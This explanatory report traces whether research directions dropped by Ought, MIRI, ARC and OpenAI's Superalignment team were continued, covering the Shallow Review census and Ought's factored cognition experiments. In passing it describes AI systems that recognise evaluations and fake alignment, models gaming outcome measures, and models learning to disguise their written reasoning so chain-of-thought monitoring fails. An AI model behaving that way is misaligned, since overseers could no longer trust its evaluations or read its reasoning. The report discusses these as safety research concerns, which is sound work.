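# Were the research directions that AI safety organizations abandoned taken up by others?

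## The three research directions and the organizations that left them

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and regulation. Universities and large AI companies do much of the alignment research, but small nonprofits started several of its research directions. A research direction, also called an agenda, is a question and a way of working on it, pursued across several papers or people.

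Three of these nonprofits later moved their main effort to something else, leaving questions in their original directions unanswered. Ought left factored cognition, which tries to solve a hard reasoning task by splitting it into small subtasks for workers who see only their own part. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) closed its team for agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and beliefs are. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. It then moved to a theory of heuristic arguments, which are formal estimates that a researcher can revise on noticing new structure.

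### Why people cannot simply check the work

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behavior line by line. A program adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model's outputs score well on some measure. A model can score well without behaving as the developers wanted, and nobody can yet read the weights well enough to be sure whether this has happened. The Alignment Research Center describes the goal as training models to be helpful and honest, and expects severe misalignment if developers scale up today's methods to large enough computers and datasets.

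Scoring an output requires a person or program that can tell good outputs from bad ones. A computer can check a formal proof, but answers to most questions people care about are harder to score. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of Ought, opened a talk on the subject with the example of a person who wears glasses and wonders whether to get laser eye surgery. An adviser, human or machine, can give a confident answer, but the person has little to check it against. They asked because they did not know enough to judge, they see the results of surgery only later, and if they have it, they never learn how they would have done without it. If training rewards the answers people like, advice that only sounds right earns the same reward as advice that is right.

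The problem grows as systems become more capable. One response is to have other AI systems do the checking, as developers already do to some extent. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026), who founded ARC, writes that even people optimistic about monitoring typically expect it to fail once a person cannot recognize malicious behavior when an AI assistant points straight at it. The person would be unable to tell a true alarm from a false one. He adds that nobody knows when that point will arrive.

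Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Ought's version was process supervision, in which people check each step of a model's reasoning and not only the final result. Ought argued that long-range questions require this approach, because the outcome isn't known when the decision has to be made, and that systems trained only on outcomes will tend to game the measure. The approach makes the large assumption that hard tasks break into steps a person can judge, and that checking those steps won't miss a serious error in how they fit together. Ought ran experiments on that assumption before it changed course.

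Researchers also disagree about what standard a method must meet. An average-case method works on the models that people have tested, while a worst-case method must work on any model that training could produce, including one nobody has seen. ARC chose the worst-case standard for ELK, so it could reject a proposal by describing one plausible case of failure, without running experiments. In one early post, ARC restated several other researchers' ELK proposals and gave one or two counterexamples to each that, in the author's view, would break it.

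Christiano's 2026 essay argues for the worst-case standard. AI systems already recognize when people are evaluating them, he writes, so a system with ambitious goals of its own and an interest in wide deployment would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Good test results would then be no evidence that the system was aligned. The objection is that a worst-case standard rules out methods that would have been good enough. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent, which leaves most of the probability on cases where ordinary methods could in principle be enough. Progress is also hard to compare across the two standards, because high accuracy on tested models is very little evidence that a method would work in the worst case.

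### Why one organization came to stand for one idea

Size probably explains most of this. When Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, made its first grant to Ought in 2018, it intended the $525,000, together with a separate grant from Christiano, to let Ought hire up to three people and to cover one to three years of work. A group that small can pursue only about one idea. When Open Philanthropy made its next grant, $1 million over two years in 2019, it summarized Ought's research as factored cognition, as did the editors of LessWrong, the web forum where much of this research first appears. ARC was hardly bigger. LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in December 2024, lists three researchers and one person handling operations.

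Some organizations also prefer questions that nobody else is working on, and people soon call those questions by the organization's name. A MIRI employee, answering donors' questions under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, said the organization tends to try things no one else is trying and accepts that many of them will fail. ARC had a similar reputation among its peers, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visitor's earlier impression of it as unusually theoretical and abstract.

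### Ought, MIRI and ARC

Ought set out to use machine learning to help people think. It published posts on factored cognition from late 2018 to the middle of 2020. During 2021 it built Elicit, an AI research assistant that searched and summarized scientific papers, and by the end of that year about 1,500 people used it each month. Funders continued to support Ought through the change. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, it had received $5 million from the Future Fund and over $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy. In September 2023 the board of Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of the staff. The board expected Ought's own operations to be minimal for the next few years, with a possible restart if Elicit ever returned profits to its investors. Elicit reported over 200,000 researchers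 a month at the spin-off. In October 2026 it advertised more than 5 million researchers in total and a product that searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials.

MIRI, founded in 2000, made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to a more engineering-heavy program, which its leaders had largely given up on by the end of 2020. A smaller team continued the agent foundations work throughout. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said its new top priority was public communication and policy change. Its leaders had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. Two months later, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares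 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to yield significant results soon enough.

MIRI today is mostly an advocacy and policy organization. At the end of 2025 it had a communications team of roughly seven people and a governance team, and supported only "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, and much of its effort went into Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Its output in autumn 2026 consisted of memos for policymakers, an experimental news channel named AI StopWatch, and the governance team's work on topics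 such as verifying how others use computing power.

Christiano founded ARC in April 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. Its first major publication was a report on ELK. In early 2022 it ran a prize competition for solutions, which drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Late that year it published a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, the starting point of its work on heuristic arguments. Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 and was back as ARC's executive director by July 2026. ARC now works on mechanistic explanations, which explain a neural network's behavior from its internal workings rather than from running it many times. It recently opened a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for estimating the behavior of small networks with random weights.

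| Organization | Direction left | Year of the move | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | Factored cognition | 2021 (main effort to Elicit); 2023 (staff and intellectual property to the new company) | Elicit, an AI research assistant |
| MIRI | Agent foundations | 2024 | Public communication and AI policy |
| ARC | Eliciting latent knowledge | 2022 (disputed) | Heuristic arguments, later mechanistic explanations of neural networks |

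ARC's row is disputed because ARC does not describe what happened as leaving. When it released the 2022 paper, it called the problem "currently central to our approach to Eliciting Latent Knowledge". By that account, ARC began work on a tool it needed and abandoned nothing. Christiano's 2026 example of what a good explanation would let people predict is that a model's accuracy will drop in new conditions because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. This is very close to the original worry.

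Still, his essay describes ARC's whole plan without mentioning ELK by name. He also acknowledges in a footnote that ARC has not recently spent much time on how explanations would help define better training objectives, because finding explanations at all is more likely to be the bottleneck. ARC's purpose may be the same, but its daily work is now on problems that come several steps before the question people associate with it. Either is a fair basis for judging whether ARC left ELK behind, and the answer depends on which one the reader uses.

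Ought made a similar claim when it called Elicit's architecture "an implementation of factored cognition", but this claim carries less weight. A literature review tool can use task decomposition without showing whether decomposition works on problems that people cannot check, which was the alignment question.

### Why it matters who picks up the work

People who fund or do research often assume that if an organization drops something worthwhile, somebody else will take it on. Some commenters on MIRI's 2024 announcement on LessWrong seemed to share this assumption. One reader, however, asked why an organization campaigning for a pause would not sponsor research on the problems it thinks people must solve during the pause, and how the departing researchers would support themselves. A MIRI staff member replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting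 it, but that they personally considered its existence net-positive. MIRI had considered keeping the team within its legal and administrative structure with separate funding, but decided against it. Other commenters welcomed the split because an independent group could raise money from people who dislike MIRI's politics. One was already helping to look for a sponsor, though nobody in the exchange offered funding.

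In a large field, it is usually safe to assume that others will continue an abandoned topic, because dozens of groups have the training to do so. The assumption is less safe when an organization chose its question because it was neglected. Ought complained in 2022 that process supervision had received surprisingly little explicit attention from alignment researchers, and Christiano wrote in 2026 that the safety community undervalues ARC's type of work. Both were recruiting at the time and had reason to stress the neglect, so their statements alone don't establish it.

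An organization's departure from a research direction doesn't show whether the direction was any good. The MIRI employee who answered donors called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that became foundational to later discussions of agency. Ought's board explained the spin-off by saying that Elicit needed to raise money and grow. A funder who takes a departure as evidence against the work may decline to fund research that its founders still rate highly, and one who assumes that nobody continued the work may pay for something other groups are already doing. Funders can check each case, since papers have authors and dates, and many grants and staff lists are public.

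## How to judge whether an abandoned direction was taken up

Public papers, grants and staff lists are of little use for judging whether a direction was taken up without a definition of what counts. A loose standard would include almost any later paper on a nearby subject, while a strict one would include only the same people doing the same work. This report applies a six-step procedure to Ought, MIRI and ARC.

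1. Write down the original question, in words specific enough that someone could tell whether anyone had answered it.
2. Date the departure, and list what the organization left unfinished.
3. Trace the people, papers, money and citations forward from that date.
4. Compare the question later researchers ask with the original one, assumption by assumption.
5. Give one of four verdicts: continued, taken up in changed form, partly taken up, or dormant.
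6. Judge separately whether anyone has solved the original question.

Whether a direction counts as taken up depends heavily on how it is worded, so it should be stated as a question that an experiment could answer either way. For example, the subject "factored cognition" can be stated as "Can people solve a hard reasoning task by splitting it among workers who each see only one piece?" The wording should come from documents the organization wrote before it abandoned the direction, because an organization that has moved on has a reason to describe its new work as a continuation of the old, as Ought did with Elicit.

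The date an organization abandoned a direction separates later work from its own backlog. Papers take months to write, so one that appears soon after a team closes usually reports what the team had already done. Some departures have no single date. Ought's took about two years, and ARC disputes that it left at all. In such cases it is better to use a range of dates and check whether the earliest and latest give different verdicts.

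Staff moves, citations and funding can each mislead as evidence that a direction was taken up. Former staff often change subject when they change employer. Some citations are only a courtesy, and they are stronger evidence when the later researchers reuse a method or test a claim. Grants usually have a stated purpose, but companies rarely publish what they spend on one question.

Comparing the questions takes the most care, because two projects with the same name can make different assumptions. One may assume that the AI system is trying to deceive its overseers, while the other assumes that it only makes mistakes. They may also differ on whether a method must work in the worst case or only on average.

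The verdict depends on what the later work would answer if it succeeded completely. If it would answer the original question, the direction continues. If it would answer only some of the sub-questions, others have partly taken up the direction. If it would answer a related question that the original organization didn't ask, they have taken it up in changed form. If there is no visible later work, the direction is dormant. Choosing between "partly" and "in changed form" takes judgment, and careful people can disagree.

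These verdicts do not measure progress. Many people can work on a direction for years without answering its question, and a direction may need no further work if one good paper has already answered its question.

### The Shallow Review

The obvious place to start tracing an abandoned direction is the Shallow Review, an annual public list of technical AI safety agendas with names, outputs and estimated headcounts. In the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), the editors complained that the field had no common knowledge of what researchers had abandoned or renamed, and why. Gavin Leech, an editor who helped start the review, added that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field.

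The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800. Arb Research, the research consultancy behind the 2025 edition, attributes the jump to its editors looking harder and to growth in the field, which it estimates at around 20 percent a year. Growth at that rate would have raised 300 links to only about 360, so the harder search probably accounts for most of the increase. Comparing raw counts across editions is therefore a poor way to judge whether a direction grew.

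*Methodology* describes how the editors compiled the 2025 edition, which covers the year to November 30, 2025. They gathered preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and the AI posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment researchers. A language model sorted the 3,000 or so candidate links, but it systematically left things out, so the editors went through the links again by hand.

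The team then divided about 70 agendas among its members. A typical entry has a summary, a theory of change (how the work would reduce risk), some names, known critiques, funders and a list of outputs. Most also have an estimate of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year. Ten friends reviewed the draft, and the editors asked 50 researchers to check their own areas.

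Two lists near the end help identify abandoned directions. The editors move an agenda to "without public outputs this year" when they know of no public work on it, and to the "Graveyard" when they know it is inactive. They usually check with the people involved first, in case they have missed something. In 2025 the first list had eight names, and the editors note that all eight are active in other ways. The Graveyard had three.

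The Graveyard's entries can be teams, institutes or only names, so an entry is evidence that an organization stopped, but little evidence of whether research on its question stopped. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the Graveyard includes MIRI's agent foundations team, with a note that some members continue to work on alignment elsewhere. It also includes the Cambridge lab of David Krueger, a machine learning professor, whose lab at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, has a regular entry in the same edition.

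The census has other defects, and the editors admit most of them. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. They use only public information, and they say they mostly capture work on problems that are easy to write a paper about, which puts early or philosophical research at a disadvantage. In 2024 they left out a researcher who studies human social instincts and had appeared the year before. They restored the entry after the researcher pointed out the omission in a comment, but a researcher who hadn't noticed would have looked inactive.

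The headcounts are rough. A range such as 10 to 100 FTEs can hide a tenfold change. The same people can appear in several entries, so summing the entries can overstate the size of the field. The 2025 entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs, which suggests that one was copied from the other.

A commenter from AE Studio, which has its own alignment research program, found that the three outputs in the company's 2025 entry had correct links but titles that matched no real paper or post. The one critique listed did not seem to exist, and its link was a placeholder. The editors say they gave language models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, but these errors got through. Anyone who counts outputs should open the links first.

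Because of these limits, the census is good for finding names and papers but much weaker as evidence that nobody is working on a direction. Its editors warn that leaving out a paper or researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance".

### Ways to reach the wrong verdict

Work can continue under a new name. In 2023 the editors listed an agenda at Anthropic, an AI company, called "externalised reasoning oversight", which aimed to have models write out their actual reasoning in a language people can read, so that overseers could catch dangerous plans. In 2024 the editors moved it to the list of agendas without public outputs. In 2025 they listed "chain of thought monitoring", which uses the reasoning a model writes out to detect misbehavior, with 17 outputs and an estimated 10 to 100 full-time equivalents. Someone who followed only the old name would have thought the idea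 was dormant just before it became one of the busier areas in the field.

The 2023 agenda included penalizing models during training for reasoning that looked dangerous, but according to the 2025 entry, this sort of pressure can teach a model to disguise its reasoning, after which monitoring stops working. Later researchers kept the idea of reading a model's reasoning but came to doubt part of the original method, so the direction counts as "taken up in changed form".

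The opposite mistake is to follow a name that now refers to different work. Shard theory began as an account of how an agent's values form out of many smaller influences on its decisions. By 2024 the editors listed it as "(Descendents of) shard theory" and described it as now more of an empirical machine learning agenda. Cadenza, a small volunteer group, kept its name while it moved from interpreting the concepts inside models to detecting dishonesty, so its recent papers should not be counted as progress on its earlier topic.

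Work inside companies may never appear in public. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, was on the 2025 list with no public outputs, and outsiders can't tell which alignment questions its staff study. "Dormant" can therefore only mean that no visible work exists. The difference between hidden work and no work may matter less to a funder than it seems, because other researchers can't build on results they never see.

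People sometimes drop a direction for a good reason. MIRI's own leaders largely gave up on their engineering-heavy program. If a program has failed on its merits, or someone has already answered the question, the lack of successors isn't neglect. Graveyard entries usually don't include a reason, so it has to come from the organization's own statements and from its critics.

Finally, some successor projects would have happened anyway. In 2023 Leech and the other editors remarked that the big AI companies seemed to be "betting the farm on scalable oversight", the broad area Ought had also worked in. If companies were already committed to the area, its growth after Ought left is weak evidence that anyone picked up Ought's own ideas. Better evidence would be a former staff member on the new project, a reused method or dataset, or a paper that tests one of the original claims. Without any of these,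 a verdict of "continued" can still be correct, since people may well be working on the same question, but the original organization deserves less credit.

### An example: OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, and disbanded it the following May. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment, led it. The team doesn't belong to any of the three main cases, and its history is short and unusually well documented.

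OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) defines the problem broadly as ensuring that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Developers currently align models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI argued that this would not scale to systems whose work people can't check.

The team's plan was narrower and easier to check. The team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it with vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems. Leike discussed the plan that month in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

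OpenAI set a deadline of four years and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, not counting later purchases. According to a footnote, solving the problem would include giving evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. One checkable version of the question is therefore whether people can build an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person and convince other experts that it is trustworthy.

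#### Weak-to-strong generalization

In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues published the team's best-known result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It concerns one part of the plan. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so they had a small model supervise a much larger one, as an analogy for humans supervising a superhuman system. They wanted to know whether the large model would copy its supervisor's mistakes or perform better than its supervisor.

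The experiment had three parts. The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and measured its accuracy. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. Separately, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best it could do. They called this the strong ceiling. The result is a score called performance gap recovered:

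performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) ÷ (strong ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of answers right, and the large model gets 90 percent after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75 percent after training on the small model's labels, the score is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 50 percent. A score of zero means the large model does no better than the small one, and a score of 100 percent means it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

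Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on a set of language tasks using labels from a model about as capable as the 2019 model GPT-2. Ordinary training typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80 percent. In the invented example above, that would raise accuracy from 75 to 84 percent. Results were much worse for predicting which of two answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots.

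A score of 50 percent can reflect a gain of only one point, as when the small model gets 88 percent, the large model gets 89 and the ceiling is 90. Researchers also need correct answers to compute the ceiling, so they can't use the score on tasks that nobody can check, which are the tasks the plan was about.

Burns and colleagues also pointed out ways their setup may be easier than the real problem. A superhuman model may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so more likely to repeat them than GPT-4 was to repeat a small model's mistakes. The language tasks also concern things people have written about at length, so GPT-4 had probably seen much of the relevant knowledge in its original training, but there might be no such text from which a model could learn a superhuman ability.

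#### What the team left unfinished

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team about ten months after announcing it, according to *Superalignment gone* (2024), a blog post that relays news reports. *Wired* reported that OpenAI would absorb the team's work into its other research efforts and that John Schulman, a co-founder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get enough computing power.

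Most of OpenAI's plan was unfinished. It included using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, understanding how models generalize from limited oversight, automating the search for bad behavior and the interpretation of models' internals, and testing the whole process on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The team had published early results on some of these but had not built the automated researcher, and the four-year deadline was more than three years away.

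#### Where the people and papers went

Leike joined Anthropic the same month and announced on X that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. That is close to the original program, and it is the strongest evidence that the direction survived. Sutskever's new company has published no technical safety work. Schulman led the remaining work at OpenAI only briefly. By the end of 2024, the Shallow Review noted that he had left OpenAI's Alignment Science group.

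The twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper had mostly moved to other subjects by the 2025 census. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao appear under chain of thought monitoring, and Burns under extracting latent knowledge. The weak-to-strong entry lists Joshua Engels, Nora Belrose and David Baek, none of whom co-wrote the paper. The name lists are loose, though, and may reflect a person's reputation as much as their current work.

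| Edition | Outputs listed | Estimated FTEs | Links in the whole review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 10–50 | about 300 |
| 2025 | 4 | 2–20 | about 800 |

Although the editors searched more widely in 2025, they found one fewer weak-to-strong paper than before. The topic's share of links fell from about one in 60 to one in 200.

Some of the apparent decline comes from how people were categorized. Five of the eight people in the 2024 entry (Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel, János Kramár, Noah Goodman and Rohin Shah) co-authored one listed paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. That paper is mainly about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides. In 2025, Shah is listed under debate instead. The 2024 headcount was probably too high, and the real drop smaller than the table suggests.

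Of the four outputs from 2025, one combines weak-to-strong training with debate, and another is a study of the method's capabilities and limitations. The editors also list the third, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, under a different agenda, so it counts twice. The title of the fourth, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, is a warning about the whole approach.

Funding is hard to trace because, for both years, the editors name only "lab funders" and the funders of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and give no amounts. OpenAI's 20 percent was the one specific commitment, and Leike's complaint suggests that the team had trouble getting access to it.

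#### Whether the agenda outlived the team

The 2024 census listed "The name 'OpenAI Superalignment Team'" in its Graveyard, and a commenter asked whether the team itself belonged there too. One of the reviewers replied that the name had changed, but that the people continuing the agenda overlapped meaningfully with the old team. The commenter answered that, according to press coverage, OpenAI had dissolved the team completely and its central people had left. The commenter had also seen no new work from OpenAI on building a human-level automated alignment researcher.

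The reviewer then pointed to OpenAI's Alignment Science group as a continuation, but said the main claim was that the agenda was alive elsewhere in the community. The commenter agreed and dropped the objection, though the discussion had shifted from whether OpenAI was still doing the work to whether anyone was. The reviewer cited no papers for either claim. The same edition's entry for Alignment Science describes the group as using reasoning models to prevent unsafe outputs, which is a different problem from building an automated researcher. The commenter seems to have been right about OpenAI. In 2025 Arb Research wrote of the company, "No named successor to Superalignment", and found no public alignment agenda there.

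Matching each part of the 2023 plan to the 2025 census gives a fuller answer.

| Part of OpenAI's plan | Closest 2025 entry | Outputs | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that help evaluate other AI systems | Supervising AIs improving AIs | 8 | 1–10 |
| Generalizing from limited oversight | Weak-to-strong generalization | 4 | 2–20 |
| Automated search for bad behavior | Various redteams | 57 | 100+ |
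| Automated interpretability | AI explanations of AIs | 5 | 15–30 |
| Testing on deliberately misaligned models | No entry of its own | – | – |
| The automated alignment researcher | Black-box make-AI-solve-it | 12 | No estimate |

The matches are approximate. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, was a large field before Superalignment existed, so most of those 57 outputs would probably have appeared without Superalignment. The last entry covers any use of existing models to improve and align later ones, which is a much looser aim than building an AI researcher that experts trust.

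Weak-to-strong generalization counts as "continued", by a small group of people, most of whom had no connection to OpenAI. The plan as a whole counts as "partly taken up" as of November 2025, when the census period ended. Researchers were working on most of the parts, but no group had published a program that combined them and included a deadline and a promised share of computing power. Leike's announcement is evidence for "continued", and enough published work from his team at Anthropic on the automated researcher itself would justify changing the verdict to that.

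Whether anyone has solved the problem also depends on how the question is defined. Burns and colleagues answered a narrow version in 2023, when they showed that a strong model can outperform the weak model that trained it, at least on some tasks. But OpenAI's own standard required convincing the machine learning and safety community, and nobody had done that by the end of the census period. The editors' 2025 list of critiques of weak-to-strong generalization includes a paper arguing that strong models may deceive their weak supervisors and an essay on whether people can safely automate alignment research at all.

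## What Ought tested about factored cognition and why it stopped

Ought's experiments tested what its researchers called the factored cognition hypothesis. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes this roughly as the idea that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into easier, self-contained subtasks. A subtask is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing what it is for. For example, if the task is a hard physics problem, a worker should be able to do their part without having seen the problem or knowing that it involves physics.

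Goldhaber and Evans call this a loose formulation, and it doesn't specify whether "complex cognitive tasks" means some of them or nearly all. Either version goes beyond ordinary teamwork, such as that of engineers who divide the work of designing an electric car but all know they are designing a car.

Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes and 100 copies of their own. Two levels of helpers make 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of thinking, which is more than a year of full-time work. Someone who spends a year on a subject gradually learns it, but each of these workers has only 15 minutes. The hypothesis is that dividing the question well can make up for that.

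### Why iterated amplification depends on it

Ought took up the question because of Paul Christiano, who sat on its board in 2018. His proposal for training powerful AI systems safely, iterated distillation and amplification, has four steps:

1. Train a model to imitate what a person does on short tasks.
2. Have a person answer harder questions by splitting them up and giving the pieces to copies of the model. This is amplification.
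3. Train a new model to give the whole team's answer directly. This is distillation.
4. Replace the old helpers with the new model and repeat.

Each new model stands in for a larger tree of workers, so nobody has to run the whole tree. Short tasks also make training data easier to collect, since developers can record thousands of examples of people doing ten-minute tasks but very few of people doing ten-year tasks.

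In his talk *Factored Cognition* (2018), Stuhlmüller argued that the approach is safer because any bad outcome would have to come through a series of reasoning steps that people endorsed. He called this far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point than training on results alone. The hypothesis itself is about ability, which matters for safety too. If systems built from small pieces are much weaker than systems trained directly on results, companies will have strong incentives to build the stronger ones, however safe the pieces are.

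Here is a small tree of questions about a tiny frog, with invented numbers:

- How many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*? **96 million**
  - What is the volume of the frog? **96 cubic millimeters**
    - How long, wide and high is it? **8, 4 and 3 millimeters**
  - What is the volume of one of its cells? **One millionth of a cubic millimeter**
    - How wide is a cell? **0.01 millimeters**

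A different worker answers each question, and the one at the top only divides one volume by the other. If the worker at the bottom mistakenly answers 0.02 millimeters, the cell's volume comes out eight times too large and the final answer falls to 12 million. The worker at the top can't notice the mistake, because both volumes look reasonable.

Stuhlmüller pointed out that trees like this can in principle run any computer program, so if the method fails, it will be because people can't find the right way to split a problem. He was least sure about problems that people normally solve after a long period of learning, such as an exercise halfway through a math textbook. A student who reaches that exercise has built up concepts and habits over weeks, and it wasn't clear to Stuhlmüller how workers with 15 minutes each could replace that.

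### Splitting up the work, 2018

In a July progress report, Ought (2018) said that it had built two prototype apps but had not yet run an experiment with several people. It ran two kinds of these experiments that autumn.

One used Mosaic, a web app that arranges questions and answers in a tree and shows each participant one question at a time. At the end of the year, Ought (2018) described seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In most sessions, the participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so most were still unsolved when the sessions ended. Ought thought its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, but doubted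 that it had reached the hard part of factored cognition.

The other was the relay experiment that Goldhaber and Evans describe. They recruited 103 programmers to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. One player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor before passing both to the next. In 48 hours of total work, the players started 40 problems and solved four. One person working alone could have solved all 40 in 13 to 60 hours.

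The longest relay had 41 players. It failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code. The line survived to the end because no player could understand the whole program and find the bug in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step. That participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

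The relay is weak evidence about the hypothesis. Players could see everything earlier players had written, so the subtasks weren't isolated, and they did not have to split problems into a tree. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Goldhaber later said in the comments that little could be concluded, because the failures might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

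### Judging answers instead of producing them, 2019

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to solve tasks piece by piece and began asking them to judge other people's answers piece by piece, an approach it called factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no point in rebuilding that ability out of small steps. The trees of subtasks needed to solve anything interesting had also turned out to be extremely large. A judgment that one answer is better than another can serve directly as a training signal for a model.

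The new experiments were a reading comprehension game. A judge had to decide, for example, what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few to see the whole review. Two experts, one honest and one trying to trick the judge, had read the review and each proposed an answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts again gave competing answers to each question, and a different judge chose between them in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the text.

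More than 60 people played, for over 150 hours a week in total. Ought had hoped the competition would produce good strategies, but the ones players invented mostly suited the rules of this game. The trees still grew too large. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without reaching an answer to the original question. Ought then had the experts agree to explore only one branch of each tree. By October, Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, even for reading comprehension.

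For its last experiment, Ought dropped the open-ended questioning and had judges check arguments that its staff had already written. Ought (2020) published the results that January. A staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They backed the claim with short quotations or with smaller claims that were backed by quotations. Another staff member added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge then saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and a claim passed only if every step did.

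The analysis covers 2,722 judgments, and 49 claims had enough judgments at every step. The table gives Ought's best results for each argument size. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| What the judges had | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
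| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Breaking an argument into steps did help people who had never read the review, but the table overstates how well the method worked, because Ought tuned the rule for combining judgments separately for each row after seeing the data. In the bottom row, the best rule was roughly to check whether even the most skeptical judge gave a step at least a 23 percent chance. Three other settings that Ought compared gave accuracies of 67, 59 and 55 percent. Calling every claim false would have been right about half the time.

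The results depended so much on the rule because judges disagreed widely about the same step, even in arguments of one to five steps. On average, judges also rated most steps as more likely true than not, including steps supporting false claims.

Splitting the task caused some errors. One writer supported the false claim that a film features high-school activists by quoting the critic calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The critic meant immature adults, which was clear from the whole review, but no 200-character quotation could show it. Ought also listed design problems in the experiment. Its own employees wrote the claims and knew what the experiment was for, and judges of the larger arguments could read somewhat more text.

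### From experiments to Elicit

Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019. The January report proposed arguments five levels deep, and eventually claims about whole collections of books, but no such experiment followed. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) presented the results on LessWrong. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, later asked there whether this was the final update and what the end of the experiments implied for alignment methods that depend on splitting tasks, but nobody replied.

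Ought may have stopped because progress was slower than it had hoped. In June 2019 Stuhlmüller hoped for relatively conclusive evidence within about a year, at least for limited sets of questions, but after six more months Ought had a method that it described as brittle. A lack of money does not explain the decision, since Ought announced $3.8 million in new donations later in 2020, including $900,000 from Christiano.

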